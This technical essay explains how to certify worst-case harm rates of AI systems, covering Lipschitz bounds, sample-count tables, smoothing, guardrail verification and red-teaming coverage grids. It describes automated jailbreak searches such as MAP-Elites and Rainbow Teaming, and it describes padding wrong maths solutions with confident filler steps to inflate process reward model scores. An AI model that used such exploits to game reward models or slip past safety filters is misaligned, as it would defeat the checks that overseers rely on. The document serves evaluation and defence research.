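Suppose a team wants a certificate of 0.2 for a flat f, with L = 1 and a total error probability of 0.05. It divides each setting into five equal parts, so every cell has radius 0.1. The certificate is L · r + 2w, so the confidence radius w can be at most 0.05. With n = 5^d cells, Hoeffding's inequality then requires

m = ln(2n/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 200 · ln(40n)

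runs in each cell. The last column of the table is for a model that never produces a harmful output during the test.

| Settings | Cells | Runs per cell | Total runs | Total if every run is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1,060 | 5,300 | 220 |
| 2 | 25 | 1,382 | 35,000 | 1,475 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 2,348 | 7.3 million | 330,000 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 3,957 | 39 billion | 1.8 billion |

At a thousand runs per second, 39 billion runs would take nearly 15 months. Going from one setting to ten increases the number of runs per cell less than fourfold, so almost all of the growth in total runs comes from the number of cells.

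The last column is lower because it uses the exact binomial limit instead of Hoeffding's. After m harmless runs in a cell, this upper limit on f is 1 − (0.05/n)^(1/m). The lower limit of zero needs no runs, so the upper limit can be as high as 0.1. The number of runs per cell then grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε². But a single harmful output in any cell would raise that cell's upper limit, and the cell would need more runs.

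In ten dimensions, dividing each setting into three parts takes fewer runs than dividing it into five. The cells then have radius 1/6, and w must be 1/60. Each of the 59,049 cells needs 26,415 runs, for a total of 1.6 billion, or 24 million if every run is harmless. By the hidden-bump argument, at least 59,049 different inputs must be tested, because that many points fit in the space more than 0.4 apart. Even perfect readings wouldn't lower that minimum for a team that reports one of its tested inputs.

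The example's assumption that L = 1 is also generous. In the sup norm, it means that moving all ten settings by 0.1 at once changes the harm rate by at most 0.1 in total. If each setting could add 0.1 to the change, L would be 10, and keeping L · r at 0.1 would require dividing each setting's range into 50 parts, which gives about 10¹⁷ cells.

### Why a uniformly safe model is the most expensive to certify

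No function takes more evaluations to certify than a flat one at the same L and ε, because a flat function makes the integrand as large as possible everywhere. When the harm rate is the same everywhere, branch-and-bound can't drop any cells, so it has to refine all of them. A model with one severe weakness takes fewer evaluations, because that weakness lets the search discard most of the space.

A uniformly dangerous model takes fewer evaluations to certify than a uniformly safe one, because f is a probability and can't exceed 1. If the harm rate is 0.9 everywhere, one accurate test gives a certificate of 0.1, since no input can be more than 0.1 worse than the one tested. If f could take any value, both models would need the same number of evaluations. The model that needs many evaluations is therefore one that is about equally safe on every input, which is also what developers are trying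 to build.

### What would lower the cost

If a regulator only needs a coverage certificate at a threshold t, each test clears a radius of (t − f(x))/L. With exact readings, t replaces max f + ε in the integral. Suppose the true rate is 5% everywhere and t is 50%. With ten settings, it is enough to divide each into two parts and use a confidence radius of 0.1, because 0.05 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5. This takes 1,024 cells and about 545,000 runs, compared with 1.6 billion for the certificate of 0.2. The reduction disappears when the threshold is close to the true rate. At t = 6%, each setting would have to be divided into 50 parts even if the tests were exact.

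Knowing that some settings don't matter helps even more. If only two of the ten affect the harm rate, and the team knows which two, the requirement falls from 39 billion runs to 35,000. But the team needs evidence beyond the tests that the other eight don't matter, because a setting that had no effect at any tested input could still have one elsewhere.

A stronger smoothness assumption reduces the exponent. Suppose the team can bound how sharply f bends as well as how steeply it climbs. With one setting and a second derivative of at most 1 in size, f can depart from a straight line between two tests by at most h²/8, where h is the gap between them. For ε = 0.01, five equal readings at evenly spaced inputs are enough, compared with 50 under the Lipschitz condition with L = 1. A bump of height ε has to be about √ε wide, so the number of exact tests for d settings grows like (1/ε)^(d/2), which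 is still exponential in d.

Some assumptions remove the exponential growth. In the extreme case, a team that knew f was constant could certify it with one exact evaluation. De Montbrun and Gerchinovitz point out that if f is smooth and strongly concave (it curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount), some algorithms need only about log(1/ε) exact evaluations. A certificate that must hold for every Lipschitz function can require (1/ε)^(d/2) evaluations on the same f. But a strongly concave harm rate has only one peak, so the assumption excludes a model with two separate jailbreaks.

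Each of these assumptions, like a smaller L, rules out some of the bumps that could go undetected between tests. De Montbrun and Gerchinovitz note that replacing L with a larger value L′ can multiply the number of evaluations by up to about (L′/L)^d. With ten settings (d = 10), doubling L can mean that a certificate requires about a thousand times as many evaluations.

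## Where can a valid smoothness constant come from?

So far the team has assumed a value for L. A value that is too large means the certificate needs extra tests, while one that is too small can make the certificate false, and the error may not be detectable from the readings.

### What a wrong L does

In the four-cell example, the highest of the six exact readings was 0.47, at x = 0.6875, and the last cell had a reading of 0.30 at x = 0.875. If f is linear between the tested inputs and climbs from 0.30 at x = 0.875 to 0.55 at the right-hand edge, x = 1, the smallest valid L is 2, and the value of f at the reported input is 0.08 below the true maximum.

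| Assumed L | Ceiling on f | Error certificate | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.501 | 0.031 | No |
| 1 | 0.533 | 0.063 | No |
| 2 | 0.595 | 0.125 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.330 | Yes |

With L = 1, the search drops the last cell after four tests because its bound is only 0.425. Further tests all go near 0.6875, so the certificate shrinks towards zero while the real shortfall stays at 0.08. With L = 4, the certificate is true, but the team can't drop any cells.

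### Estimating L from the readings

The steepest slope between any two readings is only a lower limit on the true smoothness constant, and a certificate needs an upper limit. Here that slope is 0.96, between x = 0.375 and x = 0.5625. Using it as the constant fails most badly when the harm rate is flat. Two equal readings give a slope of zero and therefore a certificate of zero, so the team would stop after two tests, even though a flat harm rate should take the most tests.

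A better estimate cannot fix this, because if L has no known upper limit, any untested region could contain a spike that reaches 1, like the narrow ones described earlier. With a highest reading of 0.47, the smallest valid certificate is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. If f itself had no upper limit, no finite certificate would be valid.

De Montbrun and Gerchinovitz also explain that a larger L unavoidably requires more evaluations. If f has its maximum inside the space and the target error is small enough, the number of evaluations needed grows at least as fast as (L/Lip(f))^d as L increases, where Lip(f) is the smallest valid constant of f. With no limit on L, no number of evaluations is enough. Bachoc and colleagues write more cautiously that their lower bound suggests certified algorithms cannot adapt to an unknown L.

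Readings can therefore refute a proposed L, but they can never confirm one.

### Doubling L when the readings contradict it

The adaptive variant of Certificate-Guided Pruning, CGP-Adaptive, relies on refutation. It starts with a guess L̂ and doubles it whenever two tested inputs satisfy

|p̂ᵢ − p̂ⱼ| − 2(wᵢ + wⱼ) > L̂ · d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where p̂ is the average at an input and w its confidence radius. Shihab and colleagues prove that, if the confidence intervals hold, no doubling can happen once L̂ has reached Lip(f). A guess that starts too low therefore ends below 2 · Lip(f), after a number of doublings that grows only with the logarithm of the initial error.

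They also state that L̂ ends at or above Lip(f), but the proof has a gap. It shows that L̂ is too small whenever a contradiction appears, but it doesn't rule out an L̂ that is too small and produces no contradiction. In the example above, a guess of 0.5 conflicts with the observed slope of 0.96, so the program doubles it to 1. No pair among the six readings has a slope above 1, so L̂ stays at 1, although the true constant is 2 and the certificate of 0.063 is false.

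The paper warns that certificates are valid only after the final doubling and that earlier certificates may exclude near-worst inputs. But a user cannot know which doubling is the last. A long run without contradictions can mean that L̂ is large enough, or that the search has not yet tested the steep part of f.

Noise makes contradictions harder to find. If two inputs are 0.1 apart and each has a confidence radius of 0.05, their averages must differ by more than 0.2 before the program will reject any L̂ at all, even zero. (Half that margin would be enough, since each average can be off by at most its own radius.)

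In the paper's experiments, the program started with an estimate L̂ of a half, a tenth and a hundredth of the true constant. It doubled L̂ 1, 4 and 7 times respectively and finished between 1.0 and 1.6 times the true value, while average regret rose from 0.029 to at most 0.032. This is good evidence that the method searches well, but weaker evidence for its certificates. The fourth doubling in the second case took L̂ from 0.8 to 1.6 times the true constant, so if the intervals held, the program had found two inputs with a slope between them above 80% of the steepest slope anywhere. The program may never find such a pair if the function has one narrow spike.

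For certificates that hold at all times, Shihab and colleagues advise starting with a guess that is at least Lip(f). This is sound advice, but following it requires an upper bound on Lip(f) from some other source.

### CLEVER and extreme-value statistics

CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), estimates L for a neural network from samples of its gradient. Let g be an image classifier's score for its predicted label minus its score for some other label. If g changes by at most L per unit of distance, an attacker has to move the image by at least g/L to make the other label score higher. An upper limit on L therefore gives a lower limit on the size of a successful attack, and CLEVER needs L only in a ball around one image.

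For a smooth function, L is the largest size of the gradient. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states that if a p-norm measures the distance between inputs, a q-norm must measure the gradient, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. For the sup norm, q = 1, so L is the largest value, over all inputs, of the sum of the settings' absolute slopes. Ten settings that each have a slope of 1 can therefore give L = 10.

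The largest gradient in a sample will usually be smaller than the largest one in the ball, by an unknown amount. CLEVER tries to estimate the difference:

1. Draw batches of random points in the ball and compute the size of the gradient at each.
2. Keep the largest value from each batch.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. Extreme-value theory allows only three families of distribution for the maximum of a large sample, and this family has a finite upper end.
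4. Use the fitted upper end as L.

In a 2018 note reported in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Goodfellow objected that CLEVER only approximates the lower limit on attack size statistically, so it is unsound as a guarantee. For example, if the steep part of g fills one millionth of the ball, 50,000 random points miss it entirely about 95% of the time, and the fitted curve then describes only the gentle part. Extreme-value theory describes the limit of very large samples, and we can't tell from a finite sample how close it is to that limit.

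### Conditions that make estimation legitimate

Measured slopes can support a certificate if the team can bound how fast the slope changes. The five readings on the dial, 2%, 5%, 11%, 8% and 3%, are 0.2 apart, and the steepest slope between neighbours is 0.30. Suppose the second derivative of f is at most H = 1 in size. Each measured slope is the average of the true slope over its gap, and the true slope there can differ from that average by at most H × 0.2/2 = 0.1. The true slope is therefore at most 0.40 between the first and last tests. It is at most 0.45 in the stretches beyond them, so L = 0.45 is valid everywhere on the dial.

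Fasiku and Tang (2026), in *A Decomposition-Based Data-Driven Branch-and-Bound Approach for Black-Box Global Optimization*, work out the conditions for several settings and exact readings. Their method fits a simple curve to f, measures slopes in the gap between f and the curve, and uses them to correct the bound on each cell. (They minimise functions, but the argument is the same upside down.) The corrected bound is valid under three conditions:

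- The gradient of the gap changes by at most H per unit of distance.
- The tests are dense, and the slopes come from close neighbours.
- The neighbours of each test lie in enough different directions.

The last condition matters because slopes measured along one setting don't limit the slope along another. Fasiku and Tang measure this with a factor κ, by which the true gradient can exceed the measured slopes even when the neighbours are very close. If each test has a neighbour along every one of d axes, κ = √d, or about 3.2 for ten settings. They multiply the measured slope by a safety factor at least as large as κ and add a margin ω. Writing Γ for a cap on κ that also limits how far away neighbours may be, they show that a covering radius of at most

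2ω / (H(Γ² + 1))

is sufficient. With H = 1, ω = 0.1, Γ² = 10 and the whole ten-dimensional space as a single cell, this is 0.018. Covering the space that densely takes about 10¹⁷ tests. Smaller cells relax the requirement within each cell, and their method also avoids much of the cost when f is a sum of parts that share only a few settings.

As with L, however, the readings can refute a proposed H but cannot confirm it, because a sharp bend, like a steep slope, can lie between tests.

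### Reading L from the weights

If the team has the model's weights, it can calculate an upper limit on L instead of estimating one. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer can multiply the distance between two inputs by at most the norm of its weight matrix. The ReLU function often used between layers replaces negative numbers with zero, which never increases the distance. The product of the layers' norms is therefore a valid L for the whole network.

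Such a product can be far too large. Consider a tiny network with two ReLU neurons:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A two-layer network that outputs |x| has a true smoothness constant of 1, but each of its layers has norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2. A stack of 20 such networks still has a true constant of 1, but the product of its norms is 2²⁰, or about a million.

Local bounds help because many neurons output zero throughout any small cell. For x between 0.2 and 0.4, the second neuron always outputs zero, so the program can delete it there, and the remaining network has norms of 1 and 1. Each cell of a branch-and-bound search could then use its own L.

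Verifiers such as alpha-beta-CROWN bound the output directly. For x between −1 and 1, each neuron is on for some inputs and off for others, so the program encloses each neuron's output between straight lines. The upper lines are (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1, so the network's output is at most 1. Adding the two neurons' separate maximums would give a bound of 2. If the bound is still too loose, the program can split the problem according to whether a neuron is on or off. After one split in this example, the network is exactly x on one side and −x on the other. This is also branch-and-bound, but it divides the states of the neurons as well as, or instead of, the input space. DeepGO, which Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska published in 2018, is closer to the searches described earlier. It runs the network at chosen points and uses Lipschitz continuity to limit the output between them,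 which restricts it to problems where only a few input variables change.

Two papers report that these methods scale poorly to large networks, though both propose alternatives and so are not neutral sources. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, report that exact bounds are often intractable and that verifiers instead compute loose bounds on small to medium-sized networks. The computation, they write, grows with the square of the number of neurons and layers. *Beyond Red-Teaming* reports that exact solvers are intractable for deep Transformers, the architecture behind language models, and that the errors of methods like alpha-beta-CROWN build up across attention layers until the bounds are too loose to be informative.

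A successful verification would also apply to only a single pass through the network, which produces the probabilities of one token. But the risk function f depends on hundreds of passes, the random choice of a token after each one, and the judge's verdict on the result.

### What the guardrail certificates cover

*Beyond Red-Teaming* avoids the Transformer altogether. A guardrail classifier of the kind it studies turns a prompt into a vector v of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A final step computes the score

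s(w · v + b), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and the classifier flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold τ. The paper verifies only this last step. It runs 10,000 known toxic texts through the classifier, draws a box around the resulting vectors, and calculates the lowest score anywhere in the box. Because s always increases, the lowest score occurs where w · v + b is smallest, and the program can minimise each coordinate separately. With two coordinates, w = (2, −1), b = 0, and a box from 0.5 to 1 by 0 to 0.8, the minimum is 2 × 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the lowest score is 0.55. With a threshold of 0.48, every vector in the box would be flagged. With a threshold of 0.80, at least one would get through.

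The calculation is exact and needs no L, because the last step is a known formula. If a box passes, the classifier flags every vector in it. The paper tried one large box and several smaller ones, each with two thresholds, but none passed on the classifiers that its authors trained from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

A failing box does not reveal a prompt that gets past the filter, because the failing vector may not correspond to any text and the method can't convert it back into one. The paper therefore checks the original texts and reports that some toxic ones scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. These scores confirm that the classifiers fail on real texts. They also mean that a single box around all the vectors was bound to fail, which running the classifiers on the 10,000 texts would have shown.

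A box can also miss most of the inputs it is meant to contain. For the Llama classifier, the single box contained only 23% of the held-out toxic texts, so even a passing certificate would not have covered the rest. Kinds of harm missing from the 10,000 texts get no certificate.

The paper's second method replaces the boxes with Gaussian distributions fitted to the same vectors. It then calculates what share of the fitted distribution the classifier would flag:

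| Classifier | Share flagged at the usual threshold | Share flagged at the cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 80% |
| BERT | 55% | 100% |

These are average rates under a fitted distribution, so they don't bound the worst case. The fit is also questionable, because on 100 held-out toxic texts the Llama classifier caught all 100 and the BERT classifier caught 86, well above the shares in the table. BERT's improvement to 100% comes from lowering its threshold from 0.48 to 0.13. Going by the paper's accuracy figures, it also flags 59 of 100 harmless texts at that lower threshold.

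### Building smoothness into a network

A developer can avoid loose bounds by training a network whose layers never stretch distances. Each layer's constant is then at most 1, and so is their product. Massena and colleagues use such networks for conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of labels guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. Since the network's constant is known, they can calculate how far an attacker could shift its scores by altering an image by a given amount, and enlarge the set accordingly. Their method works on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and adds almost no computation to ordinary conformal prediction.

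The developer has to impose the constraint during training, so a red team that receives a finished model can't use this approach. The constraint also prevents the network from separating a harmful input from a harmless one very close to it, because a score with constant L can only go from 0 to 1 over a distance of at least 1/L.

### Gaussian smoothing

A team can also make a finished system smooth by adding random noise to its input. Let Z be a standard normal variable, and define the smoothed harm rate as

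f_σ(x) = E[ f(x + σZ) ]

The original f can be as steep as it likes, or even jump. As long as its values lie between 0 and 1, f_σ has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(σ√(2π)). The proof compares two inputs, x and y = x + h, with h > 0:

1. Both smoothed values are averages of f over a bell curve of width σ, one centred on x and the other on y.
2. The difference f_σ(y) − f_σ(x) is largest if f = 1 wherever the curve around y is the higher of the two, and f = 0 elsewhere. The curve around y is higher beyond the midpoint between x and y.
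3. For that f, the smoothed value at y is the probability that Z exceeds −h/(2σ), and the value at x is the probability that Z exceeds h/(2σ). The difference is the probability that Z lies between −h/(2σ) and h/(2σ).
4. That interval has width h/σ, and the density of Z is at most 1/√(2π). The difference is therefore at most h/(σ√(2π)).

Swapping x and y gives the same limit on a decrease. In several dimensions, only the noise along the line from x to y matters, so the same bound holds for Euclidean distance. The bound cannot be improved, because a function that jumps from 0 to 1 reaches exactly this slope after smoothing.

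For σ = 0.1 the constant is about 4. To get L = 0.5, the value assumed for the dial, σ would have to be 0.8, which is most of the dial's range. (If the noise pushes the setting beyond 0 or 1, the system can use the nearest permitted value, and the bound still holds.)

When harm is rare, a sharper version of the bound is much more useful. Massena and colleagues describe a result from randomised smoothing that limits how fast a transformed version of f_σ can change. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of Z, the result implies

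f_σ(y) ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(f_σ(x)) + d(x, y)/σ )

Suppose the smoothed harm rate is 1% at a tested input and σ = 0.1. At a distance of 0.1, the Lipschitz bound allows a rate of up to 41%, but this bound allows only 9.2%. If the rate must stay below 20%, each test covers a radius of 0.148 instead of 0.048. In ten dimensions, that reduces the number of tests by a factor of tens of thousands.

Smoothing needs no extra runs during testing. In each run, the team shifts the input by freshly drawn noise and scores one output, and the average of these scores estimates f_σ directly. The confidence radius must still account for sampling error. Massena and colleagues point out that the first work to use smoothing for conformal prediction omitted this correction, and that later work added it.

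The drawback is that the certificate applies to the smoothed system. Suppose that f = 1 on a sliver of the dial of width 0.01 and f = 0 everywhere else. At the centre of the sliver, smoothing with σ = 0.1 gives

f_σ = P(−0.05 < Z < 0.05) ≈ 0.04

A team could correctly certify that the smoothed harm rate never exceeds 5%, even though the original system produces harmful output every time at the centre of the sliver. The certificate protects users only if the operator also adds the noise in deployment. Even then, each attempt by an attacker who aims at the sliver has a 4% chance of success, which gives a 64% chance of at least one success in 25 attempts. The noise also moves ordinary users' inputs just as far.

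### Knowing how a setting works

The fourth source is knowledge of the system itself. In the nuclear example, a limit on how fast k-effective can change with water thickness would have to come from physics.

For some settings of an AI system, a valid smoothness constant L follows from how the setting works. Suppose an operator sends a share x of all requests to one model and the rest to another. If their harm rates are a and b, the overall harm rate is x · a + (1 − x) · b, which changes by |a − b| per unit of x. Harm rates lie between 0 and 1, so L = 1 is always valid, without any tests.

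A less trivial case is the temperature of a language model. The model gives each possible next token a score, and the sampler chooses a token with probability proportional to e^(β · score), where β is 1 divided by the temperature. Fix one prompt, and let n be the maximum number of tokens in a response. Let R be the largest possible difference between the scores of two permitted tokens at the same position. Then f, as a function of β, has a Lipschitz constant of at most R√n/4:

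1. The derivative of f with respect to β equals the covariance between the verdict (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and a sum S. The sum has one term for each token in the response, which is that token's score minus the average score that the sampler would have drawn at that position.
2. Each term averages zero, whatever came before it, and varies over a range of at most R. Its variance is therefore at most R²/4, and the variance of S is at most nR²/4.
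3. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. The verdict's is at most 1/2 and that of S is at most R√n/2, which gives R√n/4.

With R = 20 and responses of up to 100 tokens, L = 50. This is large, but there is only one setting to cover. For temperatures between 0.5 and 1, β runs from 1 to 2, and 250 cells of radius 0.002 are enough for an error certificate of 0.2 with 95% confidence. The same Hoeffding calculation as before gives about 1,840 runs per cell, or 460,000 in total, which is feasible for a team. The set of permitted tokens must not depend on the temperature, which excludes samplers that cut off tokens below a certain probability. The judge's errors have the same effect as before.

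The certificate covers every temperature in the range, but only for that one prompt. The sampler's formula does not bound how much rewording the prompt can change the harm rate.

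## What does covering most categories of attack prove?

Without a valid L for changes of wording, a team can't calculate how far the result for one tested prompt applies to nearby prompts. It can still sort attacks into categories and count how many categories it has covered. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the main aim of AI red-teaming in practice as coverage, meaning a comprehensive view of a system's possible harms. If testers report covering 95% of the categories, readers may conclude that little danger is left.

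### Keeping the worst example in each cell

An ordinary search for the worst input tends to return many versions of the same attack. Quality-diversity search looks for a strong example of every kind instead. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, developed for problems such as robot design. The user picks a few features, for instance a robot's height and weight, and divides their ranges into a grid. For attacks on a language model, the search then works as follows:

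1. Start with some prompts, place each in the cell that matches its features, and keep only the most harmful prompt in each cell.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and alter its prompt.
3. Run the new prompt, score the output and find the cell that the new prompt belongs to.
4. Store the new prompt if that cell is empty or holds a less harmful one. Return to step 2.

The result is an archive with at most one prompt per cell. Mouret and Clune warn that some cells may stay empty, either because nothing fits them or because the search never finds what does. They measure coverage, the share of fillable cells that a run fills, separately from how good the stored examples are.

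Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) applied the method to attacks on language models in *Rainbow Teaming*. Each cell in their grid pairs one of ten risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, with one of ten attack styles, such as role play or misspellings. One language model rewrites a stored prompt to fit a chosen cell. Another compares the target's answers to the old and new prompts and keeps the prompt that drew the less safe answer. After 2,000 rounds against Llama 2-chat 7B, about 92% of the prompts in the archive drew unsafe answers.

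The team then used 12 archives of this kind to train the model to refuse. On prompts from three archives held back from training, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when the team ran the search again on the retrained model, the success rate reached 39%. Although the training set had examples from every cell of the grid, many cells still contained other prompts that worked.

A full grid can also hold fewer distinct attacks than it has cells. When Samvelyan and colleagues switched off a filter that rejects near-copies, the success rate rose to 99%, but the search reused the same effective prompts in several cells. *T-MAP* (2026), which applies MAP-Elites to AI agents, likewise cautions that archive coverage is not a definitive measure of diversity.

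### Visited, exploited and repaired cells

In their preprint of August 2026, Shihab and Afrin separate three things that "covered" can mean:

- The search has tested at least one input in the cell.
- The search has found a successful attack in the cell.
- After a repair, someone has established a valid upper limit on the severity of every attack in the cell.

Published figures mix the first two. *AutoPI* (2026) reports the share of its attack categories with at least one success, and *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories a run activates. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) combines 9 risks with 12 strategies, and its first 500 successful attacks covered more than 95 of the 108 combinations in one of its two test settings. A high number here means that the search explored widely and that the model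 is vulnerable to many kinds of attack.

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports visits and exploits separately, on a grid of 625 cells that sorts prompts by how indirect they are and how much authority they claim. On GPT-OSS-20B, MAP-Elites visited 36% of the cells and found exploits in 146. GCG, which optimises a string of text added to the prompt, visited 35% and found none, so a team that ran only GCG would have missed all of these exploits despite having almost the same coverage.

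On GPT-5-Mini, MAP-Elites visited 72% of the cells and found no exploits. Munshi and colleagues call this model's behaviour "uniformly safe", which goes further than their evidence. The search never reached 173 cells, and it tried an average of only about 33 prompts in each of the others. The scoring may also have hidden borderline answers. Only scores above 0.50 count as exploits, and no method scored above 0.50 on this model. The paper lists equal weights for the judges' yes-or-no votes and their probabilities. Under such a rule, an answer that no judge votes unsafe can't score above 0.50, however close the judges came to voting unsafe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says more generally that finding no risks in red-teaming does not imply that the risks are low.

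### What a certified fraction bounds

Suppose a team has done the hardest version and holds a valid upper limit for most cells. Let the severity of a cell be that of the worst attack in it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team has repaired a fraction ρ of the cells and certified that none of them now exceeds ε. Let U be the highest severity among the other cells before the repair, and ζ the largest increase that the repair caused in any of them. Shihab and Afrin's finite-cell theorem has three parts:

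worst cell ≤ the larger of ε and U + ζ

average over cells ≤ ρ · ε + (1 − ρ) · (U + ζ)

share of cells above ε ≤ 1 − ρ

The proof only has to split the cells into repaired cells, which are at most ε, and the others, which are at most U + ζ and make up 1 − ρ of the total.

The term ζ is there because training against some attacks can make others more effective. *AutoPI* cites a case in which developers trained a model on machine-generated attacks that clustered around two templates, and the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

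If a team has repaired 95 of the 100 cells in a grid to ε = 0.02 and knows nothing about the other five, U + ζ could be as high as 1 in those five. The average severity is then at most 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.069, and at most 5% of the cells exceed 0.02. Both bounds are useful, but the bound on the worst cell is still 1, as it was before any testing.

Even the average can be misleading, because it gives each cell equal weight. Shihab and Afrin also state a version weighted by how often attacks fall in each cell. If 40% of real attacks fall in the five unrepaired cells, the bound on the average rises from 0.069 to 0.412. Attackers who discover an unrepaired cell will target it, which increases that share.

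### Why no fraction below one bounds the worst cell

One might hope that the worst remaining severity shrinks in proportion to the uncovered fraction, so that repairing 95% of the cells removes 95% of the danger. Shihab and Afrin prove that no rule of this kind can hold, with a construction that works for any grid of at least two cells:

1. Give every cell the same severity, g.
2. Repair any number of cells perfectly, so that their severity is zero, but leave at least one untouched. Suppose the repair does no damage elsewhere.
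3. The untouched cell still has severity g, so the worst case is exactly what it was before.

The cells are all alike, so it makes no difference which ones the team repairs, and choosing them at random doesn't fix the rule. Random choice does help when few cells are dangerous. If only one cell in 100 is dangerous, a random choice of 95 includes it 95% of the time. But a search like MAP-Elites leaves out the cells that its alterations rarely reach, rather than a random set, and a different attacker may reach those cells easily.

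A controlled experiment shows how large the gap can be when severities vary. Shihab and Afrin gave each of the 576 cells in a 24 by 24 grid a known severity between 0 and 1, with a few dangerous regions and many harmless ones. They ran MAP-Elites and, at several points, set the severity of every visited cell to 0.0167. The last column shows the proportional rule's predictions.

| Evaluations | Covered fraction | Worst remaining severity | Proportional rule |
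|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.29 | 1.0000 | 0.727 |
| 500 | 0.55 | 0.9542 | 0.467 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.9542 | 0.197 |
| 2,000 | 0.96 | 0.6162 | 0.057 |
| 4,000 | 0.998 | 0.1490 | 0.019 |
| 8,000 | 1.00 | 0.0167 | 0.017 |

Raising the covered fraction from 0.55 to 0.82 didn't lower the worst case. At 0.96, the worst remaining cell is almost eleven times as severe as the rule predicts, even though the theorem limits the average to about 0.04. At 0.998, only one cell remains, and its severity is 0.1490.

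The experiment checks only the arithmetic, as the paper acknowledges, because the program overwrites the severity of each visited cell instead of repairing a real model. It is also easier than testing a real model, because one evaluation reveals a cell's single severity. Testing every cell would have taken 576 evaluations. A cell of real prompts contains too many to test, and each visit reveals the harm rate of only one prompt.

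### Padding a wrong solution

In their tests on real models, Shihab and Afrin attack process reward models, which score each step of a worked solution. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several solutions or to train other models. An attack edits a correct solution to a maths problem so that the final answer is wrong. It counts as an exploit if the overall score goes up, and its severity is the size of the increase. The grid has 25 cells, for five kinds of edit at five strengths.

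On Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the search attacked 107 solutions with 45 evaluations each. It found 44 exploits in 10 of the 25 cells when the overall score was the mean of the step scores, and one exploit when it was the minimum. The largest of the 44 raised the score by 0.294.

The difference comes from padding. If a solution has k steps with mean score r, and the attacker appends m steps with mean score u, the overall mean changes by

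m/(k + m) · (u − r)

If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, their mean is 0.6. Adding four confident "checking" steps that score 0.9 each raises the mean to 0.75 but leaves the minimum at 0.2. The padding doesn't have to be deceptive. In a control run, filler with no content also worked, and all 47 exploits came from the two kinds of edit that added padding. Rewriting the weakest step can still raise the minimum. On the harder problems of the MATH-500 benchmark, the search found 19 exploits under minimum scoring, though with much smaller gains than under the mean.

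The number of exploited cells indicates little about how severe the exploits are. On a second model, a process reward model from RLHFlow, the search found exploits in all 25 cells, but the largest gain was 0.005, about one fiftieth of the largest gain on Qwen's model.

The researchers then repaired Qwen's model by training it briefly on the exploits they had found. In the first trial, a fresh search turned up one exploit instead of 44, with a gain of 0.0012. In a stricter trial, they trained the model on attacks from one half of the problems and searched the other half, 54 problems, before and after training. The number of problems with an exploit fell from 8 to between 2 and 4, depending on the training run. The largest gain fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, so more than half of it remained.

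MAP-Elites contributed little to this. Random edits and a plain run through the whole grid found exploits in 12 cells, compared with 10 for MAP-Elites on the same budget, and training on their attacks repaired the model about as well. Shihab and Afrin therefore claim only that the archive is useful as a record that others can audit.

### From counting cells to measuring gaps

To bound the worst case, the team has to know how far an untested attack can be from a tested one. Shihab and Afrin's metric-cover theorem is the ceiling from the dial example, tested risk plus L times the covering radius r, applied to a repaired model. With noisy audits, where every estimate is within ν of the truth simultaneously, it becomes

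worst risk ≤ highest audited estimate + ν + L · r

The covered fraction doesn't appear in this bound at all.

The paper tries taking the distances from the 5 by 5 grid, counting 1 between different kinds of edit plus a quarter for each step in strength. The largest observed ratio of change in severity to distance gives L = 0.46, and the target for the repair is 0.02. Auditing the top 5 cells or the top 20 gives the same ceiling of 0.48, because both leave out one whole kind of edit and r stays at 1. Auditing all 25 cells brings r to zero and the ceiling to 0.02.

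The paper rightly labels these figures as diagnostics, not certificates. The value of L is only the steepest slope observed, so it may be too low. More fundamentally, the grid's distance doesn't account for the maths problem or the wording of the edit. Two attacks in the same cell are at distance zero, so the Lipschitz condition would require them to have the same severity. Their severities differ, since about five in six of the problems had no exploit even though the search applied the same kinds of edit to them. No finite L is therefore valid for this distance, and the r of zero covers only the 25 labels, not the attacks behind them. A usable distance would have to compare complete attacks, including the problem and the text.

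Attacks that fit none of the five kinds of edit are outside the grid. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for a related mismatch between the population a test's designers had in mind and the one the system serves. The percentage covered also depends on how the categories are chosen. A grid with one cell is fully covered after one test, and splitting every cell in two can halve the covered fraction without any change in the model.

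### Coverage by volume

Measuring the share of the space by volume avoids arbitrary categories. *ModelGuard* (Carpenter, Ivanov and colleagues, 2021) does this for a robotics problem. A monitor checks whether a given model of a vehicle could have produced a short record of the vehicle's behaviour for some value of the model's hidden parameters, such as position and speed. If no value fits, something may be wrong with the vehicle.

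ModelGuard draws parameter values at random and measures the mismatch between the model's output and the record. A mismatch within the tolerance settles the matter, because the model can produce the record. A larger one rules out that value and, since the model has a known Lipschitz constant L, all values within a distance of

(mismatch − tolerance)/L

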